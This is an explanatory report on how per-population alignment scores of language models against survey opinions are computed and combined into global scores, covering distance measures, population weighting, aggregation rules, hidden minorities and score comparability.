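# Whose weights count when alignment scores are aggregated across populations

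## What a global alignment score is and which choices it contains

A global alignment score is a single number for how closely an AI model's answers match the opinions of many groups of people. Researchers compute it in two stages. First, they compare the model's answers to survey questions with those of each population, meaning any group that is compared separately, such as a country, a language community or a social group. Each comparison yields an alignment score, which in this report runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a closer match. Then they combine these scores into one global score, which a developer can use to rank models or track one model across versions.

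The first stage is mostly measurement. The second also depends on how much each population should count, which surveys cannot determine.

### From a survey question to an alignment score

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a worldwide set of countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset built at the AI company Anthropic. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions and people's answers to them. Of the questions, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs and values that has run since 1981.

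One of the questions asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The economy was chosen by 41.2% of respondents in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. A country's answer distribution consists of the shares of respondents who chose each answer to a question. Durmus and colleagues derived the answer distribution of Anthropic's model from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The model assigned 1.35% to a strong economy.

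The next step is a distance between the two distributions. Durmus and colleagues took the Jensen-Shannon distance, subtracted it from 1 so that higher means closer, and averaged over the questions. For a model $m$, a country $c$ and $n$ questions,

$$s_{m,c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(1 - d\big(P_m(q),\,P_c(q)\big)\right)$$

where $P_m(q)$ and $P_c(q)$ are the answer distributions of the model and the country on question $q$, and $d$ is the distance.

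To get the Jensen-Shannon distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their midpoint $M = (P+Q)/2$ and measure how far each lies from it:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

This quantity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the distance is its square root. Both are 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The upper limit of 1 holds only with base-2 logarithms, which is why *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), a study of simulated survey populations, uses them. With natural logarithms, the upper limit of the divergence is about 0.69.

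Most survey questions have ordered answers, but Jensen-Shannon measures ignore the order. For this reason, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses the Wasserstein distance to compare models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move along the scale. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One model puts all its probability on the neighbouring answer, "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". The Jensen-Shannon distance is 1 in both cases, so both models score 0. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. Dividing each by 3, the largest possible distance on this scale, and subtracting the result from 1 gives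 scores of 0.67 and 0.

The choice of distance measure also affects how high the scores are. The table shows the calculation for the democracy question, assuming for simplicity that everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy.

| Country | Chose "a strong economy" | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 1 − normalised Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
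| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The three countries rank in the same order under every measure, but the United States' score for the same answers ranges from 0.55 to 0.79. A score of 0.8 therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure produced it, and scores from studies with different measures do not belong in one ranking.

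Even a plain average over questions gives more weight to topics with more questions. If a survey has thirty questions on religion and five on the economy, religion counts six times as much. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how much this matters for accuracy scores on 160 questions in 11 value dimensions, first counting each dimension equally and then each question equally. The switch made little difference to the ranking of models by average accuracy (rank correlation 0.933), but it changed the ranking by how evenly accuracy was spread across countries much more (0.567).

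Some researchers calculate the score from individual answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of Europe, compares a model's most frequent answer with each respondent's answer, then averages the results within groups. Under this method, no model can score 1 for a group whose members disagree, because one answer cannot match all of them. A score that compares distributions of answers can reach 1 even when members disagree, and the rest of the discussion assumes scores of this type.

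### A recent case with 66 countries

On GlobalOpinionQA, the answers from Anthropic's model were closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When Durmus and colleagues asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond, its answers became more like those of respondents in that country, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect.

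Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, ran a larger comparison, covering eight models and the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. They kept 144 of its 259 questions, dropping, among others, those that have a factual answer or call for life experience. They prompted each model to write out a percentage for every answer, "based on your understanding of how humans may respond", rather than reading off its probabilities. They measured distance with the normalised Wasserstein measure of Santurkar and colleagues.

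OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.8621. Every model's scores differed considerably between countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8972 for the United States and 0.8948 for Chile, but 0.7881 for Myanmar and 0.7855 for Egypt. China was among its six lowest countries, although the model comes from a Chinese company. These patterns seem fairly stable. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers or changed the examples in the prompt, the new country scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher for every model.

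The 0.8621 is already a global score, a plain average over 66 entries. India, with more than a billion people, and Andorra, with fewer than a hundred thousand, each count for one sixty-sixth. The United Kingdom counts twice because the World Values Survey lists Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately. None of this is a mistake, but it means the score does not measure the model's agreement with humanity as a whole.

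### Agreement with what people report

An alignment score measures how closely a model's answers agree with what people tell an interviewer, which is different from good conduct. If most of a population endorses a cruel view, a model raises its score there by repeating it. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions that a model should perhaps not match. They offer their metric as a way to find failures of representation and warn against optimising it blindly. Durmus and colleagues make no definitive claim about the ideal level of cultural representation.

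The answers a researcher scores also differ from the answers a user gets. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, re-examined their own method by comparing the percentages a model writes out with the probabilities that determine which answer it gives. They prompted three models to answer as people from a particular country. On 37% of the World Values Survey questions, the top answer in the written percentages differed from the most probable answer. The written percentages still earned better alignment scores (0.843 to 0.875, against 0.765 to 0.804), although the two sets of top answers were about equally accurate. The written percentages scored better because they were spread over several answers, as human opinion usually is, while the probabilities were concentrated on one or two.

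That spread can produce a high score by coincidence. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained on virtually no Mongolian text, matched Mongolia's answers more closely than those of 64 of the other 65 countries and regions. Answers in Mongolia happen to be divided almost evenly among the options, so a flat distribution is close to them. When Liu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of distribution in a way that favours the model's actual top answer, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

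It is less clear how far stated opinions predict behaviour. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that language models declare with the values they act on in concrete decisions and found only a weak match. It found a weak match in people too, so people's survey answers have the same problem. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites several studies that find persistent gaps between what models state and what they do, and several others that find stated values predict behaviour in specific settings. In its own tests, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than that model's own answers did. Anyone who wants to know how a model will treat people in some country needs to test that directly. The alignment score measures only whose opinions the model's answers resemble, which is still worth knowing.

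### Populations, weights and the combining rule

Suppose there are $K$ populations and model $m$ has the alignment scores $s_{m,1}, \dots, s_{m,K}$. A global score is a function of these scores and a set of weights:

$$G(m) = F\big(s_{m,1},\dots,s_{m,K};\; w_1,\dots,w_K\big), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Defining a global alignment score requires choosing the list of populations, the weights $w_k$ and the combining rule $F$. It helps to distinguish these choices because a change in one can look like a change in another. For example, splitting a country into two entries in a plain average doubles its weight relative to each other country, even though every entry still has equal weight.

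The list of populations determines whose disagreement can show up in a global score. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on how models should handle human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim of success has to state whose preferences define success. In their example, two groups of equal size answer a question with two options. Option A is preferred by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but a model gives 20% for the first and 80% for the second. When the groups are pooled, both the people and the model split 50 to 50, so the model matches perfectly even though it is off by 60 percentage points in each group. A global score should therefore combine the scores of separate populations, because pooling everyone's answers first lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

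Two common starting points for the weights are person weighting and equal weighting. Person weighting counts each population in proportion to its number of people, so that $w_k = n_k / \sum_j n_j$, where $n_k$ is the size of population $k$. Many papers call this population weighting. Equal weighting counts every population the same, so that $w_k = 1/K$. Making the weights proportional to $n_k^\tau$ gives person weighting when $\tau = 1$, equal weighting when $\tau = 0$, and intermediate weightings for values in between. Researchers can also introduce weights without noticing. Pooling all respondents weights each country by the number of people the survey interviewed there, and *Cultural Divergence Preservation* gives countries equal weight to keep sample size from affecting its result.

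The most familiar combining rule is the weighted average, $F = \sum_k w_k s_{m,k}$, in which a high score in one population can make up for a low score in another. The minimum rule, $F = \min_k s_{m,k}$, uses only the model's lowest population score, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for it. A family of rules between these two has an inequality aversion parameter, ε, which sets how much extra the low scores count.

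### One set of scores, three winners

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Four populations total a billion people, and a developer must pick one of three models.

| Population | People (millions) | Share of people | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.900 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B | 80 | 0.080 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| C | 15 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
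| D | 5 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

With person weighting and an average, each score counts by its population's share of people:

- X: 0.900 × 0.80 + 0.080 × 0.60 + 0.015 × 0.50 + 0.005 × 0.40 = 0.7775
- Y: 0.900 × 0.65 + 0.080 × 0.75 + 0.015 × 0.80 + 0.005 × 0.45 = 0.6593
- Z: 0.900 × 0.60 + 0.080 × 0.62 + 0.015 × 0.61 + 0.005 × 0.58 = 0.6017

X wins, and population A decides it. A alone contributes 0.72 to X's total, more than Y collects from all four populations together.

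With equal weighting and an average, each score counts for a quarter:

- X: (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.575
- Y: (0.65 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 4 = 0.6625
- Z: (0.60 + 0.62 + 0.61 + 0.58) / 4 = 0.6025

Now Y wins because of its scores in B and C, which hold less than a tenth of the people. The minimum rule ignores the weights and compares only the lowest scores, which are 0.40 for X, 0.45 for Y and 0.58 for Z, all in population D, so Z wins.

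| Method | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, person weighting | 0.778 | 0.659 | 0.602 | X |
| Average, equal weighting | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.603 | Y |
| Minimum rule | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.58 | Z |

The rows describe the same models and differ only in how much each population affects the score. X scores 0.40 for the five million people in D. If that rose to a perfect 1.00, X's person-weighted score would rise by 0.003, which is smaller than the noise in most surveys. Its equally weighted score would rise by 0.15, enough to put it ahead of Y.

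The result also depends on which populations are surveyed. If the survey had not covered D, Y would rank first under the minimum rule, because its lowest remaining score is 0.65, compared with 0.60 for Z and 0.50 for X.

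## Choosing the populations and finding the minorities inside them

A population that nobody surveyed has no alignment score, so its weight is zero under every combining rule, including the minimum, which can only be taken over scores that exist. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) lists the countries in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, only four of which are in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than a hundred million people, is missing. A model could mismatch every opinion held there without lowering its global score on this survey.

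Surveys also leave out some people in the countries they cover. The European Social Survey, for example, samples people aged 15 and over who live in private households, which excludes prisoners and people without a home. Filling a gap with the average of neighbouring countries only gives those neighbours more weight.

### Countries, languages, cultural regions and social groups

Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 text benchmarks that test how well language models fit particular cultures. They labelled each benchmark by how it defines its groups, and a benchmark could have more than one label. Region, which includes countries, was used in 80 benchmarks and language in 61. Far fewer used gender (13), socioeconomic status (12), age (9), religion (8) or ethnicity (7). The review's figure of 37.9% for region is its share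 of all 211 labels, and region appears in 76% of the benchmarks.

Countries are the most common choice of population partly because the big surveys sample by country. There is also a good case for using them, since people in one country share laws, schools and news. But according to the literature review in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, some researchers argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while others argue that nations shape values more strongly than social divisions do.

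Grouping people by language fits how they use a model better than grouping them by country, because a user picks a language and usually never states a country. But speakers of one language can belong to very different societies. A person-weighted score for Portuguese speakers would mostly reflect Brazil rather than Portugal. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) tested models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese and found that ability in a language does not guarantee a match with its speakers' values. It measured each country by the share of people in favour of each topic. These shares correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 for most pairs of countries, so a model that is close to one country will usually look fairly close to the others too.

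Cultural regions are groups of countries with similar values. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) assigns countries to regions using two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Grouping countries this way leaves fewer populations to compare and gives each a larger sample. However, a country's unusual opinions can be lost in the regional results, just as a minority's opinions can be lost in the national results.

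Social groups, such as Muslims or people without a degree, span countries and overlap with one another. A 70-year-old Muslim woman belongs to at least three such groups, so weighting each group by its size would count her once for each. To avoid this, a researcher can combine the characteristics into cells that do not overlap, such as Muslim women over 65, and score each cell, but the cells quickly become small as more characteristics are added.

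The same survey answers can be grouped into populations in several ways, so nobody has to settle on one list. But the choice affects the global score, because when every population has equal weight, splitting or merging populations changes how much the people in them count.

### What country and social position explain in Europe

A list of countries would be enough if opinions within each country were nearly uniform. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by Wightman, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University, is the best test so far of whether they are. They used the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, 20 times each and always in English.

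Because they scored the models against each respondent separately, they could average the scores by country or by any of 15 social characteristics. They chose not to weight countries by population. The table shows some of the gaps, averaged over the ten models.

| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| Most comfortable on household income | Least comfortable on household income | 0.039 |
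| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Muslims had the lowest average alignment score of any social group, 0.035 below the overall mean. Scores were also lower for people who are unemployed, less educated or uninterested in politics, and for people who do not feel part of the ethnic majority. These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' averages also range only from 0.581 to 0.745. The gap between Protestants and Muslims is almost a third of that range.

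Wightman and colleagues suspect that part of the religious gap comes from the questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, where most models either refuse to answer or support equal rights. A developer may decide to leave such a gap open, but that should be a deliberate choice, and a developer who scores only countries can't make it because country scores don't show the gap.

Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same social mix, to check whether some countries scored low only because, for example, few of their people have degrees. The spread between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the widest spread, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

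They also tried to predict each person's score from country, from the 15 social characteristics and from both. Country alone explained between 7.3% of the variation (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6), with most models between 15% and 22%. The social characteristics together explained about as much. Using both raised the figure to between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model. Country and social characteristics therefore carry mostly different information, and a list of countries misses much of what the survey could reveal. Even with both, more than half of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it is probably noise in individual answers, and some could come from groups that the 15 characteristics do not capture.

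How much country explains depends on the questions. For most models, it explained much less on the 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to follow rules, than on the full set, which includes political topics such as climate change and European unification. The case for using countries is therefore stronger when measuring political opinions than when measuring personal values.

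### How an average hides a minority

In the example from the previous section, Model X scores 0.80 in population A, which has 900 million people. That score is compatible with the following split:

| Part of A | People (millions) | Model X |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 810 | 0.85 |
| Minority | 90 | 0.35 |
| All of A | 900 | 0.80 |

X's score of 0.80 in population A averages 0.85 for the 90% majority and 0.35 for the 10% minority (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.80). The minority has 90 million people, more than population B's 80 million, and its score is lower than the 0.40 that X gets in population D. Yet the minimum over the four countries is D's 0.40, so someone who applies the minimum rule to protect the worst-off would focus on five million people in D and overlook the minority in A.

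The person-weighted average cannot reveal the minority either. It is 0.7775 whether or not A is split, because its two parts together contribute as much as A does whole.

Hidden groups can also change which model wins. Z won under the minimum rule because it scored at least 0.58 everywhere. But its 0.60 in A could come from 0.63 for the majority and 0.33 for the minority. If Y scores 0.65 in both parts of A, its lowest score is still 0.45, so it beats both X and Z.

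How bad can the situation behind an average be? If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average is $s$, the share of people who score $t$ or less can be at most

$$\frac{1-s}{1-t}$$

For A, with $s = 0.80$ and $t = 0.35$, this gives 0.31. The average is therefore compatible with 277 million people scoring 0.35 or lower. The European results suggest that real gaps are much smaller, at least when researchers average over many questions and look at one social characteristic at a time. A gap of 0.50 between two parts of a country would be about ten times the gap between Protestants and Muslims. Still, a group can agree with everyone else on most topics and disagree sharply on the few that matter most to it.

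All this assumes that A's score is the average of its groups' scores. Researchers usually pool the answers of everyone in a country first and then compare the result with the model, which can make things worse. With the Wasserstein distance, the pooled score is never below the average of the group scores:

$$s_{m,A} \;\ge\; \sum_g p_g\, s_{m,g}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of A's people who belong to group $g$. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of errors that cancel, the pooled score is 1 although each group's score is only 0.40. (The Jensen-Shannon distance offers no such guarantee, and the pooled score can land on either side of the average.)

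### What existing benchmarks and methods can see

Most benchmarks do not compare distributions. Wu and colleagues class 102 of their 105 benchmarks as majority-focused, meaning that they test a model against a culture's dominant or typical pattern. The classification depends on the metric. A benchmark that counts correct answers is majority-focused, and one that measures the distance between distributions is "diversity-aware". Only GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and the Korean benchmark KorNAT are diversity-aware.

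Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with food in Singapore, where a benchmark built around the most common dishes would miss people who need halal or vegetarian meals. The 97.1% figure covers many kinds of benchmark, including tests of dialect, stereotypes and everyday knowledge, so it does not mean that nearly all opinion studies ignore disagreement. A distance-based metric can still hide minorities. GlobalOpinionQA, for example, counts as diversity-aware but compares the model with whole countries.

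Even the better metric, the Wasserstein measure, can help a minority very little. Suppose that on every question, nine tenths of a country answer yes and the same remaining tenth answer no. A model that always answers yes gets full marks on a majority-focused benchmark. The Wasserstein measure gives it 0.90 for the country, although its score for the minority is 0. A model that answers yes 90% of the time gets a perfect 1.00 for the country but only 0.10 for the minority. When two groups disagree this completely, no single set of answers can score well for both. Scoring them separately at least shows how well the model matches each group.

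A model can also score high by treating a whole group as one typical person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) points out that studies comparing a model's average with a group's average don't rule this out.

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can be used to study disagreement within a country without defining groups in advance. It starts by correlating the answers of every pair of respondents. If most people share the same view, a single factor explains much of the agreement between them. If they do not, the first factor is not much stronger than the second. The method also gives each respondent a "cultural competence" score, which measures how closely they agree with the consensus. The name is misleading here because someone with a minority view scores low however well they know their own culture.

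Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on 12 topics. They asked ten models, with six wordings each, to answer as someone from each country, then compared the consensus among the 60 sets of model answers with the consensus among people. On religious values, the two matched on 80% to 100% of questions, but the models' answers were more uniform than people's. The models' answers were also more uniform on science and technology, but their consensus matched the human one on fewer than half of the questions. So models can overstate how much people in a country agree, and the models' consensus can differ from theirs.

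The study does not, however, identify the separate cultures inside a country. Pothugunta and Lalor sorted the countries beforehand by ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups, which ranges from 0.011 in Japan to 0.657 in Peru. They labelled the five lowest-scoring countries single-culture and the five highest-scoring multi-culture, then fitted a single consensus for each country and topic. After correction for multiple tests, the two sets of countries differed significantly in the uniformity gap between models and people on only one topic, happiness and well-being.

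Their formula would also struggle with a sharply divided country, because it uses the absolute size of each person's link to the main factor and drops the sign. If two camps gave exactly opposite answers, only the sign would separate them, so both would look like competent members of one culture. A researcher using the method to find minorities should keep the sign and also look at the second factor.

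### Who chooses a model and who has to use it

Averages also hide minorities in people's ratings of models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models available in late 2023. The participants rated the models' replies from 1 to 100. The models are long outdated, but one of the experiments still clearly shows how the choice of raters can affect everyone else.

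Kirk and colleagues asked what happens when one group picks a model and another group has to use it. They worked with samples from the United States and the United Kingdom that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. In each run, they drew a small panel and selected the model its members rated highest on average. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. They then measured each group's welfare as its members' average rating of the chosen model. The groups were the whole national sample, people who were not men, people who were not white and people under 45.

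Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with low average welfare. In the United States, panels of men did worse for the whole sample than representative panels of the same size. Panels of white participants did better than representative ones for the whole sample but worse for non-white participants.

Each group affects the overall average in proportion to its size, so the average can rise even when a minority's ratings fall. Suppose 70% of the population is white, and switching models raises white participants' average rating by 2 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. The overall average still rises by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 points.

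It is more surprising that white panels could beat representative ones at all. The best model for the overall average is by definition the one with the highest average rating in the whole sample, and a large enough representative panel would find it. A white panel can only do better because the ratings from a panel of 100 are noisy. Probably the white majority's favourite models were also the overall favourites, and panels without minority participants picked them more reliably. If so, excluding minority participants improved the choice for the overall average but worsened it for the minority.

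Kirk and colleagues warn that their national samples are too small to be representative on characteristics they did not balance, so some differences may be noise. They also cannot tell whether the groups wanted different answers to the same questions or talked about different things. They let panels choose between existing models, and training a model on each panel's feedback might have had different effects.

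Even the most popular model left many people unsatisfied. In the US sample, participants usually saw only four models at a time, yet no model was the top pick in more than 45% of the conversations it appeared in.

### Searching for hidden groups

The natural first step is cross-tabulation, which splits each country's population by characteristics such as age, religion and ethnicity, and then by pairs of them. It is best to fix the list before looking at any scores, so that nobody can choose the groups that make a model look good. The list should include whatever divides people in that country, which may be region, caste or language rather than the standard characteristics.

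Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, grouped 2,012 World Values Survey respondents in Singapore by sex, six age groups, three ethnic groups and seven religious groups. They kept a cell only if at least 30 people in it had answered. The table compares the number of cells they kept with the number these categories could produce.

| Characteristics crossed | Possible cells | Usable cells |
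|---|---|---|
| Sex and age | 12 | 12 |
| Sex and religion | 14 | 14 |
| Sex and ethnicity | 6 | 6 |
| Age and ethnicity | 18 | 13 |
| Age and religion | 42 | 27 |
| Ethnicity and religion | 21 | 8 |

Some of the missing cells describe groups with almost no members, but others describe real communities. For example, Indian Hindus (109 respondents) and Indian Muslims (36) were included, but Indian Christians were not.

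The search was still worthwhile, because a single score for Singapore would hide the differences between its groups. Tan and colleagues asked models to answer as a member of each group and checked how often they predicted the group's most common answer. Before any extra training, seven open models averaged 48.9% accuracy for Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24 and 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Of the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, the five with the lowest accuracy were all Malay or Indian.

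It also helps to repeat the search for minorities on each topic separately. In Singapore, all groups shared the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions. They differed most on religion and least on trust and membership of organisations. An average over all questions understates the disagreement on topics such as religion because it includes many questions on which the groups agree.

Cross-tabulation finds only groups that the survey recorded, but low percentiles of individual scores can point to others. The researcher scores every respondent, as in the European study, and reports the 5th or 10th percentile in each country next to the average. If everyone in each part of A had the same score, the 5th percentile for X would be 0.35, against a median of 0.85, which would reveal the minority before anyone had identified its members. The researcher can then check what the lowest-scoring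 respondents have in common.

Some people disagree with the majority on any question, and even a model that matched the country perfectly would be far from their answers, so a low percentile does not prove that there is a hidden group. Low scores point to a group if the model is far from the same people's answers on question after question. One check is to shuffle the answers to each question among a country's respondents and recompute the individual scores. Shuffling leaves the country's distribution on each question unchanged but breaks up any group that consistently answers differently. If the real 5th percentile is well below the shuffled one, the low scores are concentrated on particular people. The percentile also has to suit the size of the group, because a minority of 2% can fall entirely below the 5th percentile without moving it much.

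Splitting the populations further quickly leaves too few respondents in each group. Crossing all four characteristics in the Singapore data would produce 252 groups with an average of eight respondents each. The usual minimum is 30, which Wightman and colleagues also use when they break social groups down by country. Even that is lenient, since a result of 50% from 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Missing answers shrink the groups further. In the European survey, about a fifth of respondents have no recorded income.

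Partial remedies include interviewing extra people from small groups, combining several survey waves, and pooling the same group across countries. In the European study, models that allowed characteristics to interact predicted individual scores only slightly better than models that added up their separate effects. This offers some support for pooling, because it suggests that social differences work in much the same way across Europe. If that holds, a researcher can estimate the score of a small cell, such as older Muslims in Sweden, from the separate effects of age, religion and country. But such an estimate assumes that the group has no distinctive opinions of its own, and the researcher may want to find out whether it does.

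Ordinary surveys are too small to include enough members of very small minorities. A survey has to interview 3,000 people to include about 30 from a group that makes up 1% of a country. The largest national sample in the European study, Italy's, has 2,865. In the invented example, D has its own alignment score because its five million people form a separate population. If the same five million lived in A, a survey of A would need about 5,400 respondents to include about 30 of them.

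## Checking that scores from different populations can be compared

In the invented example, the minimum rule chose Model Z because its lowest score, 0.58 in population D, was higher than the lowest scores of X and Y. Finding a model's lowest score requires comparing scores from different populations. Z's 0.58 in D counts as a worse match than its 0.60 in A, which is right only if scores mean the same thing in both populations. They may not, because people in D could disagree more, or the survey questions could translate badly there, lowering every model's score.

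### What each combining rule needs

Welfare economists faced the same problem when they tried to combine different people's wellbeing. Amartya Sen set out a framework for it in 1970, which Kevin Roberts and others developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that the framework identifies which ways of rewriting the numbers keep all the real information in them. For example, switching from centimetres to inches changes the numbers but not the lengths they measure. If a rule ranks the options differently after such a conversion, its ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

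The numbers in this framework can measure things other than wellbeing. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) mentions life expectancy as one possibility. Alignment scores also fit, with populations in place of people and models in place of the options that a society chooses between.

| Combining rule | Rewriting that never changes its ranking of models | What must be comparable across populations |
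|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Adding a different constant to each population's scores, or multiplying all scores by one positive number | Differences between scores |
| Minimum | Putting all scores through the same increasing function | Levels of scores |
| Product | Multiplying each population's scores by its own positive number | The meaning of zero |

The average requires score differences, but not score levels, to be comparable across populations, because it lets a gain in one population offset a loss in another. If the questions in D were badly worded and a better survey raised every model's score there by 0.20, every model's equally weighted average would rise by 0.05 and Y would still win. Under the minimum rule, the lowest scores would become 0.50 for X, 0.65 for Y and 0.60 for Z, so Y would replace Z as the winner.

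Multiplying scores is useful when populations have scales of different lengths. If a change of method halves every score in D, every model's product also halves and the ranking stays the same. Weights can enter as exponents, giving $\prod_k s_{m,k}^{w_k}$. With equal weighting, Y wins the example with a product of 0.176, against 0.132 for Z and 0.096 for X. The best-known rule of this type is John Nash's bargaining solution, which multiplies people's gains over a fallback outcome. But d’Aspremont and Gevers point out that rescaling each population's scores separately still assumes a shared zero. Adding a constant to one population's scores can therefore change which model has the highest product.

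According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some rules need still more comparability. A rule that raises each score to a power between 0 and 1 before adding them up, so that low scores count extra, needs comparable levels, differences and zeros. By contrast, Arrow's impossibility theorem, which a later section covers, assumes that no comparisons between people are possible.

The framework only covers score transformations that are the same for every model. Some distortions in alignment scores favour one model over another within the same population, and then even averaging the scores can put the wrong model first.

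### Scores in united and divided populations

Disagreement within a population changes what a score means. For a yes-or-no question, the score under the normalised Wasserstein measure is 1 minus the gap between the population's share of yes answers and the model's.

| Share of the population answering yes | Model that always says yes | Model that splits its answers evenly | Lowest possible score |
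|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A score of 0.60 is the best that a model that always gives the same answer can get in the 60% population, but a model can get 0.60 in the 90% population by tossing a coin. The lowest possible score also varies between populations, so zero does not mean the same thing in each, which is a problem when scores are multiplied.

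On a scale with more than two ordered answers, the best single answer is the population's median. The highest score that a single-answer model can reach is

$$s_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} P_i\,\lvert i - \text{median}\rvert$$

where $R$ is the number of possible answers and $P_i$ is the share of people who chose answer $i$. The further people's answers lie from the median, the lower this cap.

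The cap applies to the European results in the previous section, because *People Are Not Just Their Countries* scored each model on a single answer per question. To check whether different ways of using the answer scale explained the results, it also scored an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. On a five-step scale, this model would score 0.75 for someone who answers "agree" and 0.50 for someone who answers "strongly agree". Its scores differed between social groups, but not in a way that could explain the main findings. Differences in how people use the scale may still account for part of the gap for some groups, especially with models such as Mistral Large that favour middle answers.

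Survey noise also lowers the highest attainable score by different amounts in different countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* measures alignment by correlating the share of people in favour of each topic with the model's share. When it repeatedly resampled people's answers and correlated the resamples with one another, the result ranged from 0.66 in one country to 0.84 in another. A model that scores 0.66 in both countries matches people in the first about as well as another sample of those people would, but falls well short of that in the second.

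Whether to correct for the cap depends on the purpose of the score. If every candidate model gives only one answer, low scores in a divided population do little to show which model is better. But a model that varies its answers can score above the cap, which is a good reason not to correct for it. In the 60% population, a model that always answers yes scores low because it never gives the answer that 40% of people would give.

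### Populations near the global average

A model can also match a population by accident. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models from 2024 or earlier to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. They used psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which describes each country's culture on six dimensions. The models' answers for the different countries were very similar and lay near the middle of almost every dimension.

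By plain distance, the models matched India best. But India is close to the average of the 20 countries, so Sukiennik and colleagues call the match "merely incidental". They propose a different measure:

$$\text{deviation ratio} = \frac{\text{country's distance from the global average}}{\text{model's distance from the country}}$$

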